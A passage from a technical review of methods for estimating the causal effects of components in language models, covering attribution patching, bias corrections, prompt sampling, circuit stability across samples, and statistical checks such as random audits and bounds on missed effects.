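| Subject–verb agreement | 0.71% | 1.25 | 32 | 0.43 |

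GUIDED-AP was 7.9 times faster than verification on the name task, took about three times as long on agreement, and missed the target on factual completion. The speed-up depends heavily on the target. At 2%, attribution patching was accurate enough on all three tasks without any exact measurements. At 0.5%, GUIDED-AP missed the target on every task in every model. Across all 27 combinations of three models, three tasks and three targets, GUIDED-AP reached the target sooner than verification only on the name task at 1% in Gemma-2-9B.

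The comparison is much more favourable to GUIDED-AP when the target is the error it reached itself. In Qwen3-32B, verification alone took 5.9 to 14.7 times as long to match that error. On agreement, for instance, verification got below 1% error in 1.2 seconds per layer but needed 21 seconds to reach 0.66%, which GUIDED-AP reached in 3.6. GUIDED-AP is therefore a good way to get more accuracy from a few seconds of computation, but a researcher with a fixed error target may not need it or may find it not accurate enough.

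### Correcting averages over many prompts

Measured errors can also correct the average effect of a component, I(n), over D prompt pairs. The researcher runs attribution patching on every pair, measures the exact effect on m of them, and calculates

estimate of I(n) = average cheap estimate over all D pairs + average error over the m measured pairs

Survey statisticians have used this formula, the difference estimator, since the 1970s. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) uses it to combine a machine-learning model's predictions with a small number of trusted labels, and notes its origin in survey sampling.

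If the researcher draws the m pairs at random, the estimate is unbiased however poor the cheap estimates are. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, gives its variance as

(1 − m/D) × S²/m

where S² is the variance of the errors across pairs. A constant error adds nothing to S². If attribution patching underestimated a head by 0.3 on every pair, a single measurement would be enough to correct the average completely.

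Suppose a head's exact effects have a standard deviation of 0.5 across pairs, and the errors in the fast estimates have a standard deviation of 0.1. With 25 measured pairs out of many thousands, averaging the exact effects gives a standard error of 0.10, while the difference estimator gives 0.02. The plain average would need 625 pairs to match that. If the errors varied more than the effects, the plain average would be more accurate. The generalised regression estimator handles this by multiplying the fast estimates by a weight, which is near 1 when they are good and near 0 when they are poor.

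A correction for the overall average can mislead when a researcher compares groups of prompts. Mozer shows that if the average error differs between two groups, applying one pooled correction to both leaves all of that difference, and taking more measurements does not reduce it. To compare a head's effect on singular and plural sentences, for example, a researcher should correct each group separately.

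Zhang and colleagues applied this kind of correction to the attention heads of Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each task, they made 1,600 exact measurements on 50 calibration prompts and averaged the errors for each head. They then added each head's average error to its average estimate for 100 other prompts. The correction used no exact measurements from those 100 prompts.

| Model | Name task | Factual completion | Subject–verb agreement |
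|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +5% | −75% | −19% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +52% | −79% | −25% |

The table shows the change in the error of the average effects, so negative numbers are improvements. The correction greatly improved the averages for factual completion, even though the measurements covered only 13% to 18% of the heads and the rest kept their original estimates. The improvements for agreement are not statistically significant. On the name task, the correction made the averages for Qwen2.5 much worse.

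Calibration takes time that a researcher could otherwise spend on verification. Where the correction helped, Zhang and colleagues project that it would make up for the calibration time after about 500 to 2,700 prompts. For analyses of 100 prompts, verification was the better use of time in every case.

The calibration measurements can also help in choosing which heads to verify on later prompts. The size of a head's errors matters more here than their average. If a head has an error of +1 on half the prompts and −1 on the other half, its average error is zero and no constant correction helps, but it is well worth verifying. Zhang and colleagues therefore predict the size of each head's error from its estimate and its past errors.

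With 16 verifications per prompt and a projected analysis of 10,000 prompts, this approach lowered the error on the name task by 12% in Qwen3-8B but raised it by 29% in Qwen2.5. It also raised the error on factual completion by about a fifth in both models, because the heads with the largest estimates already had the largest errors. Where learning helped at this budget, it took between 1,900 and 24,000 prompts to break even, a range that includes a variant that learns from curvature instead of exact measurements.

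### How the choice of measurements biases the correction

The difference estimator is unbiased only if the choice of what to measure is unrelated to the errors. On each calibration prompt, Zhang and colleagues measured the 32 heads with the largest estimates, not a random sample. A head's average measured error therefore covers only the prompts on which its estimate was among the 32 largest.

Suppose that on half the prompts a head has an estimate of 1.0 and an exact effect of 0.7, and on the other half an estimate of 0.1 and an exact effect of 0.2. The errors (exact minus estimate) are −0.3 and +0.1, which average −0.1. If the researcher measures the exact effect only where the estimate is large, the correction is −0.3. This changes the average estimate from 0.55 to 0.25, while the true average effect is 0.45, so the correction doubles the size of the error from 0.10 to 0.20. More measurements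 chosen the same way would not help. In general, a correction improves an average only if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice its size.

An estimate can be large because the effect is large or because error has inflated it, so choosing components with large estimates also tends to favour overestimates.

Zhang and colleagues consider selection bias a plausible explanation for the failure on the name task in Qwen2.5. Their curvature variant does not select by size, because it estimates the second-order error of every head on every calibration prompt, and it lowered the error of the averages on that task by about 8%. This provides some support for the explanation but is not conclusive, since the variant also uses a different kind of information. The name task also included prompts with new templates and names, which may have contributed to the failure.

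Checking whether errors recur cannot rule out this bias. In Qwen2.5, the heads' average errors in one half of the calibration prompts correlated with those in the other half at 0.69 on the name task and 0.62 on agreement. The correlation was slightly higher on the name task, yet that was the task where the correction did harm. Both halves contained measurements chosen by size, so the errors could be similar across the halves and still differ from those on the other prompts.

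The same bias arises on a single prompt when the errors of the verified components, rather than those of a random sample, are used to correct the other estimates. In the example with eight components, the four with the largest estimates have a median error of 0.175. Adding this to the other estimates would raise the total error from 0.34 to 0.44. When Zhang and colleagues tried this correction, it raised the error in eight of nine combinations of model and task, and nearly doubled it on the name task in Gemma-2-9B.

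Random sampling is the simplest remedy for selection bias, but a researcher can still favour some measurements over others. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021) show in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* that a suitable weighting removes the bias as long as every item has a nonzero probability of selection. A method that normally picks the largest estimates can meet this condition by making a small share of its picks at random.

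A common weighting divides each measured error by its probability of selection. Suppose the researcher measures the head above with probability 0.9 when its estimate is large and 0.1 when it is small. Each measured error of −0.3 is then multiplied by 1/0.9 and each measured error of +0.1 by 10, so the average over many draws is −0.1. However, a few heavily weighted measurements can make the result noisy. Skalnes and Oberst (2026) point out in *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* that simple random sampling can be more precise when the probabilities come from a very poor predictor.

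They also recommend fixing the number of measurements instead of deciding independently at random whether to measure each prompt. Suppose a head has an error of 0.2 on each of 1,000 prompts, and each prompt has a 5% chance of selection. This gives 50 measurements on average, but the actual number typically varies by about 7. With 57 measurements, the weighted average error would be 0.228, even though every measurement gave exactly 0.2. A fixed sample of 50 removes this noise. The benefit is greatest when the errors have a consistent sign, as those of attribution patching often do.

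### What it took to measure everything

To score the single-prompt tests, Zhang and colleagues needed the exact effect of every neuron in the layers they studied. They measured these effects by enumeration, treating each neuron as one component. In Gemma-2-9B, measuring one layer on one prompt took 53 to 125 seconds on one GPU, depending on the task. At those rates, the 12.9 million measurements for three layers, three tasks and 100 prompts per task would take about 21 hours, and measuring all 42 layers on a single prompt would take roughly 40 to 90 minutes.

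Enumeration was faster than some of the approximations. On the name task, correcting 256 neurons with five second-order steps took 169 seconds per layer and left an error of 1.3%, while measuring all 14,336 neurons exactly took 125 seconds.

GUIDED-AP is most useful when there are too many components to measure them all, such as separate neurons at every position of a long prompt, but researchers can fully check its accuracy only when they can measure every component. Nobody knows whether errors share a sign as often in the larger problems as in the smaller ones. The random sample gives some protection, because a researcher who sees about as many positive errors as negative ones in it can leave out the correction.

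When there are few prompts, there is less reason to estimate the importance of attention heads instead of measuring it exactly. Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 exact measurements of heads in Qwen3-8B in 14 seconds on short factual prompts. At that rate, measuring all 1,152 heads on all 100 test prompts would take about 17 minutes. Their calibration, which learns to correct approximate measurements, took 6 to 18 minutes per task, including loading the model, so computing exact averages over 100 prompts would have taken about as long.

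## Sampling the prompts

Measuring every attention head exactly on 100 prompt pairs removes approximation error but leaves sampling error. I(n) is an average over all the prompts the task could include, so another 100 pairs would give a slightly different estimate.

If a component's effect has standard deviation s across prompt pairs, and a researcher draws D pairs independently, the standard error of the average is

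s/√D

Suppose a component has an average effect of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1. With 25 pairs, the standard error is 0.2, as large as the effect. With 400 pairs it is 0.05, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.1. Halving the width of that interval would take 1,600 pairs.

The number of pairs needed depends on the coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation divided by the absolute value of the mean. Reducing the standard error to 10% of the mean requires 100 × CV² pairs. This component has a CV of 5, so it needs 2,500 pairs, while a component with a CV of 0.5 needs 25.

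The standard error applies only to the population the researcher samples. For the name task, Kramár and colleagues used all 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 ways of filling one sentence template with three different names from a set of six. Measuring all 120 leaves no sampling error for that population, but it does not measure how the effect would change with different wording.

### Why the top components look too important

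Suppose none of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small has an average effect on a task, but each head's effect has a standard deviation of 1 across prompts. With 400 pairs, the largest of the 144 estimates will typically be about 2.6 standard errors above zero, or 0.13. With a million components, the largest would be about 4.9 standard errors above zero, or 0.24, which is more than the real effect of 0.2 in the first example.

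The same thing happens, to a lesser degree, when the components have real effects. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for how much the best of K noisy candidates is overestimated on average:

(1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured effects, h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and κ is the average largest value among K draws from a standard normal distribution (2.6 for 144). The formula has a second term for errors that all candidates share, which averages zero on a fresh set of prompts. If the true average effects of the 144 heads are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, the top-ranked head looks like this:

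| Prompt pairs | Standard error | h² | Measured effect | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| 400 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| 1,600 | 0.025 | 0.94 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

Real effects are usually more concentrated than this, which reduces the overestimation. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a study of randomised experiments, found in simulations that overestimation was worst with small samples, large noise and near-ties. When there was a clear winner, the overestimation was small, and correcting for it often increased the total error. A head that dominates a task therefore needs little correction, but one that barely made the top 20 probably ranks that high partly by chance.

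The remedy is to choose components on one set of prompts and measure them again on another. The new average is unbiased because the errors on the new prompts are unrelated to why the components were chosen. Patching the chosen components on the original prompts would remove the error of a gradient estimate but not the sampling error. Remeasuring ten heads on 400 new pairs takes only 4,000 patched runs.

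*SOTA or Luck?* (2026) measured the same bias on AI leaderboards. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, it chose the best model on a random half of the tasks and scored that model on the other half. Over 200 random splits, the winner's score on the first half was too high by an average of 1.96 percentage points. A correction estimated by resampling the first half reduced this bias to 0.18 points, so a similar correction might help researchers who have too few prompts to hold some out.

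### Effects that disappear from the average

The next table shows three invented components on 100 prompts.

| Component | Effect | Absolute value of the average | Average absolute value | Power mean, exponent ½ | Power mean, exponent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.2 on every prompt | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Q | +1 on 50 prompts, −1 on 50 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| R | 5 on one prompt, 0 on the rest | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0005 | 0.5 |

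Q could be a head that favours whichever name comes first, which helps only when that name is the right answer. It ranks last if the researcher averages first and then takes the absolute value, but first if the order is reversed. Kramár and colleagues define importance in the first way, although their gradient estimates average absolute values. They measure how far effects cancel across prompts with a ratio:

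1 − |sum of the effects| / sum of the absolute effects

The ratio is 0 for P and 1 for Q. Their subsampling estimator takes the absolute value last, so it would rank Q near the bottom. The two methods therefore rank components by different quantities on a task with many prompts. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) describes the same cancellation in sums of a component's scores over token positions.

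Averaging absolute values tends to overstate a component's effects when they are only estimates, because positive and negative errors no longer fully cancel as they would in an ordinary average. If a component has no effect on any prompt and its estimates are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, its average absolute value will be about 0.08 however many prompts the researcher uses.

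R scores low with either order because its average effect is only 0.05, even though it has by far the largest single effect. A random sample of 100 prompts also has a 37% chance of containing none of the prompts on which a component like R matters. *Circuit-Diff* (2026), which studies one fact in several phrasings, uses power means to distinguish rare, strong effects from recurring ones. It raises each score to a power, averages the results and then reverses the power. An exponent of 2 favours components with a strong effect on any one phrasing, while ½ favours those with effects on many phrasings. In the table, R ranks above P with the first exponent, but its score is close to zero with the second.

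Another approach is to group the prompts before averaging. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) clusters prompts by their component scores and finds a separate circuit for each cluster. This can give a rare mechanism its own average, but it relies on single-prompt estimates, which are the noisiest. Saving the effect on every prompt and looking at the largest values takes no extra runs.

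### How much circuits change with the sample

Méloux and colleagues measured how much effects vary across prompts in GPT-2 small. The standard deviation of a connection's exact effect was often about half the mean, a CV of 0.5. They plot exact effects for the name task and for the task of completing a year with a later one.

Edge attribution patching, the gradient estimate for connections, often had a CV above 1, which means an average needs at least four times as many prompts for the same relative precision. Méloux and colleagues attribute the higher CV to noise from the approximation. But part of the increase comes from underestimating the effects, because the gradient estimates generally had smaller standard deviations than the exact effects, and their means were smaller by an even larger factor.

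The paper's conclusion that each connection has a low signal-to-noise ratio holds for a single prompt, but averaging over prompts improves the ratio. Even with a coefficient of variation of 1, averaging over 100 prompts reduces the standard error to 10% of the mean. The larger problem is that a circuit needs a cut-off, and small errors can change which connections fall just above it.

Méloux and colleagues tested how much a circuit depends on the sampled prompts by using the bootstrap, which estimates sampling error without new data. From a dataset of D prompt pairs, it draws D pairs with replacement, so some appear more than once and about 37% are missing. They did this 100 times, each time finding a circuit with EAP-IG, which applies integrated gradients to connections. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number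 that appear in either.

| Model | Year completion | Name task | Subject–verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | – | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.69 |

The average overlap was 0.561. One circuit had a perfect score, which is trivial because it has only one connection. Without it, the average would be 0.50. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, and none of the other circuits reaches it.

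These figures are worrying, but the Llama results are hard to interpret. The circuits are tiny, with about seven connections for the name task, so replacing one connection lowers the index to 0.75. Their outputs also differed from the full model's on 66% to 69% of name-task prompts and 75% to 80% of agreement prompts, so some of the instability may come from a search that failed to find a working circuit. The name-task circuit in GPT-2 small is a better test because it has about 20 connections and differs from the model on only 11% of prompts. An overlap of 0.67 means that two such circuits share about 16 connections.

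Average overlap was higher with new datasets for the same tasks (0.790) and with paraphrased prompts (0.799). Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to changes in wording than to sampling noise. However, new samples should vary about as much as bootstrap samples of the same size, so the tests probably differ in some other way. For Llama-3.2-1B on the name task, the circuits' error was 0.66 in the bootstrap test but 0.15 with new datasets.

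The choice of method added more variation. Méloux and colleagues found 330 circuits for year completion in GPT-2 small when they varied the sampling, the replacement values, the estimator and the way of combining scores. Of the model's 32,491 connections, 464 appeared in at least one circuit, but only seven in more than 80% of the circuits.

One response is to leave borderline components undecided. *Certified Circuits* (2026) repeats the search with random deletions and keeps only the components selected often enough. On image classifiers, repeated runs of the whole procedure with different random seeds had an average overlap of 0.973, but this does not show that a new dataset would give the same circuit.

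### Whether unstable circuits matter

In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) argue that better scoring can reduce the variance from resampling. Their method, CEAP (conductance-based edge attribution patching), changes how EAP-IG calculates scores. Both methods move the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in small steps and compute a gradient at each step. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the total change in the activation, whereas CEAP multiplies each gradient by the change in the activation during that step and adds up the products.

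Suppose an activation goes from 0 to 0.9 in the first of two steps and to 1.0 in the second, with gradients of 1 and 5. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the total change, which gives 3 × 1.0 = 3.0. CEAP multiplies each gradient by the change in its own step, which gives 1 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.1 = 1.4. EAP-IG gives the second gradient too much weight, since the activation changed by only 0.1 in that step. Wu and colleagues prove that when the output is a sum of separate contributions, CEAP ranks them in the order of their exact effects, while EAP-IG may not. The proof does not cover interactions, which real models also contain.

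They tested both methods on two GPT-2 and two Pythia models, using the same three tasks as Méloux and colleagues. They drew four samples of 1,000 from about 10,000 prompts per task and compared the resulting circuits, treating each sentence template separately. CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as EAP-IG's, and reproduced the model's behaviour about as well. This supports using CEAP, though each comparison uses only four samples.

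Better gradients cannot remove all of the instability, because it also occurs in methods that don't use gradients. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) applied ACDC, which removes connections one at a time after patching them in real runs, to five Pythia models. The task was to copy a word from earlier in a sequence, with words drawn from four frequency bands and a mixed control set. Circuits from fresh samples of the same band overlapped by an average of 0.795 in the smallest model and 0.385 in the largest.

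Yet the circuits were largely interchangeable. Connections found for only one band helped on the other bands nearly as much as on their own. In the four larger models, a core of connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Keeping only the connections found in most samples raised accuracy by about five percentage points. Méloux and colleagues had acknowledged that their measure, which counts every connection equally, might miss such a stable core. This evidence suggests that the list of connections in a single circuit is unreliable, but that circuits with different connections may still reflect the same mechanism.

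The lists are probably less stable when the components are finer. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found that circuits of heads and MLPs were highly consistent within a task, while circuits of single neurons were much less so.

### Different wording

Wu and colleagues are more worried about rephrasing. They found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts and compared them. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the prompts fell into two groups of templates, and the circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Circuits also depended on the template in the other tasks and in Pythia-160M. They conclude that it may be impossible to find a comprehensive circuit for a task, since nobody can test every possible template.

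Some of this variation may come from differences in what the model has to compute rather than in the wording. In some of their agreement templates, the noun that determines the verb comes early and the model has to carry its grammatical number past another noun, while in others that noun is the last word of the prompt. Méloux and colleagues found much more overlap between paraphrases, but they did not paraphrase the agreement task, and they averaged scores over many prompts before choosing a circuit.

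*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) used a different method and similarly found that circuits for the name task cluster by template, although in a Gemma model finer details of the prompt also mattered. Sun compared average effects between addition problems with different numbers of digits in Gemma-2-2B, and grouped problems whose rankings of connections correlated at 0.6 or more. This gave about five families, such as problems with numbers of equal length.

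Templates also affect the standard error. Suppose a component's average effect varies between templates with a standard deviation of 0.6, and its effect varies within each template with a standard deviation of 0.8. The total standard deviation is still 1. With D prompts divided evenly among T templates, the standard error is

√(0.6²/T + 0.8²/D)

The standard error is 0.05 for 400 prompts from 400 templates, but 0.30 for 400 prompts from four templates. Adding more prompts from the same four templates would hardly reduce it. A bootstrap that resamples single prompts would miss the variation between templates, so the researcher should resample whole templates.

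### Very poor scores on single prompts

Wu and colleagues' third kind of variance is in how well a circuit works from one prompt to the next. They measure this with unfaithfulness:

|1 − (change in the circuit's metric) / (change in the full model's metric)|

Both changes are measured from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. A perfect circuit scores 0. On one agreement prompt, a circuit with about 800 connections scored around 20, while most prompts with the same template had low scores. The variation persisted when each prompt had its own circuit, so averaging over prompts was not the main cause.

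They consider this variance mostly harmless because the extreme scores come from dividing by a number close to zero. If the full model's metric changes by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21, the score is 20, but the difference is only 0.20. If the changes are 1.0 and 0.6, the score is 0.4, but the difference is twice as large. In their experiments, prompts with small changes tended to have worse scores but smaller differences. Importance is also spread over more connections on these prompts, so a circuit of fixed size captures a smaller share of it.

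This is a good reason not to treat a score of 20 as a catastrophic failure. But it does not resolve Méloux and colleagues' concern, which is about variation in the exact effects, and those do not involve this division. That variation determines how many prompts an average needs.

### Dividing a fixed number of runs

A researcher who has enough compute for 40,000 patched runs could measure 1,000 components on 40 prompt pairs each. If each component's effect has a standard deviation of 1 across prompt pairs, every average would have a standard error of 0.16. The researcher could instead measure every component on 20 pairs, then measure the top 50 on 400 new pairs each. This takes the same number of runs but reduces the standard error to 0.05 for those 50.

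The risk is that the first stage drops a component that has a real effect. If nearly all the other components have no average effect, a component with an average effect of 1 has a better than 99% chance of reaching the top 50 by absolute value, but one with an average effect of 0.2 has only about a 15% chance. Screening on few prompts therefore works for finding large effects.

Kramár and colleagues' version alternates between the two stages. It measures every remaining component on one more pair, ranks them by their average absolute effect so far, and then finishes measuring the top N/D components on all D pairs. Each stage takes about N runs. They note that it finds large effects early only if those effects appear on many pairs, so it would be slow to find component R.

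Using the same pairs for every component makes the ranking more precise. Suppose the effects of two components each have a standard deviation of 1 across prompts and a correlation of 0.8. The difference between the effects has a standard deviation of 0.63 if the researcher measures both on the same pairs, but 1.41 on separate pairs. Separate pairs would require five times as many prompts for the same precision.

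With subsampling, the researcher can draw a new prompt pair for each random subset. Each component is then in only a fraction p of the m patched runs, so its variation across prompts averages out over mp runs instead of m. If effects add up and vary independently, the variance of the estimate is approximately

s²/(mp) + S/m

where S is now the sum of the other components' average squared effects. Suppose ten components each have an average effect of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the rest have negligible effects. A standard error of 0.05 then takes:

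| Method | Patched runs | All runs |
|---|---|---|
| 144 components, one at a time | 57,600 | 58,400 |
| 1 million components, one at a time | 400 million | 400 million |
| Random subsets, p = 0.01, new pair for each | 44,000 | 131,000 |
| Random subsets, p = 0.01, ten subsets per pair | 47,000 | 57,000 |

For a million components, random subsets take thousands of times fewer runs than enumeration, but for 144 they have little or no advantage. The choice of p did not affect the standard error on a single prompt pair, but a larger p reduces it when the prompts are sampled too. Raising p to 0.03 would reduce the 44,000 patched runs to 17,000, but it would also increase the bias from interactions.

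Drawing a new pair for every subset gives the lowest variance per patched run but triples the total number of runs. At p = 0.01, using each pair for ten subsets reduces that total by more than half and loses little precision, because a given component is rarely in more than one of the ten. With a small population, such as the 120 name pairs, the researcher can save the clean and corrupted runs for every pair and still choose a pair at random for each subset.

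## How estimates are checked

Researchers can check an estimate directly by comparing it with the exact effect. But they use estimates when measuring every component would take too much compute, so they can make a full comparison only on smaller problems, such as a small model, a short prompt or a few layers. Even these checks can take a lot of compute. In one test by Kramár and colleagues, only six token positions in each prompt can have an effect, but measuring every neuron of Pythia-12B at those positions on all 100 prompt pairs takes about 440 million patched runs.

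### Measures of accuracy

Four measures are in common use:

- Mean absolute error is the average size of the difference between the estimate and the exact effect.
- Rank correlation compares the order of the estimates with the order of the exact effects. It is 1 if the orders match and about 0 if they are unrelated.
- Recall of the top K is the share of the K largest exact effects that are also among the K largest estimates.
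- The cost of verified recall is the number of runs it takes to compute the estimates and then measure components exactly, starting with the largest estimates, until the K largest exact effects have all turned up.

The next table applies them to four invented estimators, W to Z, with K = 2. The last row leaves out the runs needed to compute the estimates.

| | Exact effect | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
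| Component A | 5.0 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Component B | 3.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Component C | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Component D | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Component E | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Component F | 0.1 | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Mean absolute error | | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Rank correlation | | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.94 | 0.43 |
| Recall of the top 2 | | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
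| Runs to verify the top 2 | | 2 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

W halves every effect, so it has the largest mean error but a perfect ranking. X and Z have the same rank correlation, although X puts only the small effects in the wrong order while Z misses B. Y and Z have the same recall, but measuring components in Y's order finds B on the third measurement, while Z's order finds it on the last.

Mean absolute error is a poor guide when most effects are close to zero. If ten components out of a million have an effect of 1 and the others have none, an estimate of zero for every component has a mean error of 0.00001. Rank correlation is also a poor guide in this case, because it depends mostly on the order of components that hardly matter.

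The measures can conflict in real tests too. Zhang and colleagues tried using curvature to learn which heads to verify on the name task in Qwen3-8B. In one setting, this lowered the mean error by 11%, but recall of the top ten fell from 99.2% to 97.0%.

The cost of verified recall is the most useful of the four measures for finding important components. It counts both stages of the work and penalises false positives only for the runs they waste. It does not help someone who needs the sizes of all the effects, and mean absolute error is better for that purpose.

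The cost depends on K, so Kramár and colleagues also combine the costs for different values of K into one number:

relative cost = exp(weighted average of ln(C(K)/K)), with weights proportional to 1/K

C(K) is the number of runs needed to verify the top K components. A researcher who already knew the right order would need K runs, so C(K)/K would be 1. The weights give the top 10 components, the next 90 and the next 900 roughly equal influence.

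This number heavily penalizes methods that need a lot of compute upfront. For the 36 layers of Pythia-12B, GradDrop's backward passes take about as much compute as 70 runs that reuse no intermediate results. Even with a perfect ranking, finding the single most important component would therefore take the compute of more than 70 runs instead of one, while finding the top 1,000 would take only about 8% more than the minimum.

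### Gradients compared with random subsets

Kramár and colleagues compared the main approaches on Pythia models with 410 million, 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 12 billion parameters. They used three single prompt pairs and two larger sets of pairs.

| Prompts | Pairs | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Country of a city ("Barcelona" or "Beijing") | 1 | Neurons |
| "Michael and Jessica" | 1 | Attention queries, keys, values and outputs |
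| Two unrelated pieces of text | 1 | Both types, tested separately |
| Name task with six names | 120 | Attention queries, keys, values and outputs |
| Choosing "a" or "an" | 100 | Neurons |

In the last task, the model must continue a request to pick up an object. The clean prompt names something like a boat, which needs "a", and the corrupted prompt names something like an apple, which needs "an". The unrelated texts test whether gradient estimates work only when the two prompts match closely. One begins "Her biggest worry was the festival might suffer", and the other is about rules and regulations.

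Kramár and colleagues used plain iteration, which measures components in random order, as the baseline. On single pairs, they compared it with subsampling, Blocks, Hierarchical search, attribution patching and AtP*. On the larger sets, they left out Blocks and Hierarchical search.

Subsampling and the group searches did better than plain iteration, but attribution patching did much better than any of them. AtP* further reduced the number of false negatives, which were already a small minority. The gap between the gradient methods narrowed when the goal was to find 90% of the top components instead of all of them. Attribution patching was only somewhat less effective on the unrelated texts, so its success does not seem to depend on a carefully matched pair.

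The comparison gave the sampling methods an advantage. Kramár and colleagues tried several settings for each one, with five random seeds per setting, and kept the setting with the lowest relative cost. A researcher would need to know the exact effects already to choose settings this way. Attribution patching still performed better, although it has no settings to tune.

The result does not establish that gradients beat sampling in general. All the models come from one family, and the components are small, which is where a linear approximation works best. The comparison measures how well each method ranks components, not how accurately it estimates the size of their effects. It also uses noising, while many researchers use denoising. In a separate test on the name task, AtP* looked notably worse with denoising, and Kramár and colleagues had no satisfactory explanation.

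Given these limits, they recommend gradient methods for heads and neurons, but ordinary patching, Blocks or subsampling for whole layers. They recommend checking first in settings unlike the ones they tested.

Later comparisons have mostly left out random subsets. For example, Zhang and colleagues compared plain attribution patching with AtP* for choosing which neurons to verify in Gemma-2-9B. Across three tasks, the remaining error was 0.91% to 1.73% of the total effect with the plain ranking and 0.90% to 1.72% with AtP*, which took about a second longer per layer. Finding a handful of false negatives would barely change an error summed over 14,336 neurons, so this result doesn't show that AtP* fails to find them.

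### Random audits

A researcher who cannot measure every component can still audit a random sample of the unmeasured ones. Suppose the audit covers 300 components and finds no effect above some threshold. If a share q of all the unmeasured components exceeded the threshold, the probability of this result would be

(1 − q)³⁰⁰

A researcher might measure about 300 randomly chosen components and find that none exceeds the threshold. If about 1% of components exceeded it, the probability of this result would be 5%. The researcher can therefore be 95% confident that at most about 1% of the unmeasured components exceed it. For other sample sizes, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of components in the sample.

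In a layer of 14,336 neurons, 1% is 143 neurons, but among the 2.7 billion neuron positions in Chinchilla on a 1,024-token prompt, it is 27 million. Enlarging the audit only slowly improves the chance of finding rare large effects. If ten of the 2.7 billion positions had large effects, the researcher would have to measure about 26% of them, or 700 million, for a 95% chance of finding even one of the ten.

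An audit works well for finding typical errors, and GUIDED-AP uses its random sample for this purpose. An audit also requires no assumption about how effects combine. But when a behaviour depends on a few components, the dangerous errors are rare, and a small audit will almost certainly miss them.

### A bound on false negatives

Patching random subsets covers many more components per run. With p = 0.01, 300 runs patch every component about three times on average, while an audit of the same size patches 300 components once. Kramár and colleagues use this to put an upper limit on the largest effect that attribution patching has missed:

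1. Rank the components with AtP* and set aside the top 1,024.
2. Patch random subsets of the rest. For each component n, let d be the subsampling estimate, which is the difference between two means.
3. Choose a threshold θ and test the hypothesis that the effect of n is at least θ in size.
4. Repeat the test for every remaining component and take the largest p-value.
5. Find the smallest θ for which that p-value is below the chosen level, such as 1%.

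Each test is a Welch t-test, which compares two means without assuming that the groups have equal variance. The test statistic is

t = (θ − |d|) / √(s₊²/m₊ + s₋²/m₋)

where s₊ and m₊ are the standard deviation and number of the runs that patched n, and s₋ and m₋ are the same for the other runs. A large t means that the estimate is far below θ compared with its standard error. In most statistical tests, the aim is to reject the hypothesis that an effect is zero. Here the aim is to reject the hypothesis that it is large.

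Testing a million hypotheses normally requires a correction because some p-values will be small by chance. This method needs no correction because it relies on the largest p-value. Suppose one of the remaining components has an effect above θ. The method will miss it only if every p-value is below 1%, including that component's. If the test is valid, that component's p-value has at most a 1% chance of being so low, however many other components there are.

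Having many components still makes the bound looser. In the earlier example, a million components have effects of 0.001 after the ten with large effects are set aside. With 2,500 runs, the standard error is 0.02. The largest estimate will be about five standard errors from zero by chance, and 99% confidence adds about 2.3 more. The bound is about 0.15, even though no remaining effect is larger than 0.001. Halving the bound would take four times as many runs.

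Kramár and colleagues found that, on a single prompt pair, the bound fell to the size of the largest real false negative reasonably early. On a larger set of prompts with no large false negative, the bound kept falling as they added runs. For that set, obtaining the bound took far less compute than verifying the top 1,024 components on every pair.

The confidence level depends partly on the assumption that the estimates are close to normally distributed, without much skew. Kramár and colleagues found that this tended to hold, but suggested that a bootstrap may be more reliable. Rare effects can violate the assumption. For example, if a component has an effect of 20 on one prompt in 100 and none on the others, its average effect is 0.2. With p = 0.01 and 2,500 runs, there is a 78% chance that no run patches the component on that prompt. The estimate would then miss the effect, and the researcher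 could report a bound below 0.2.

The method also assumes that interactions are weak. In the earlier example of a behaviour that needs 100 components, each has an effect of −3 but an expected estimate of only −1.1 at p = 0.01. If attribution patching had missed all 100, more runs would bring the bound down towards 1.1 and increase confidence in it, even though the true effect size is 3. Repeating the test at p = 0.001 would expose the problem, because the expected estimate would be −2.7, but patching each component as often as before would take ten times as many runs.

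### Models with known circuits

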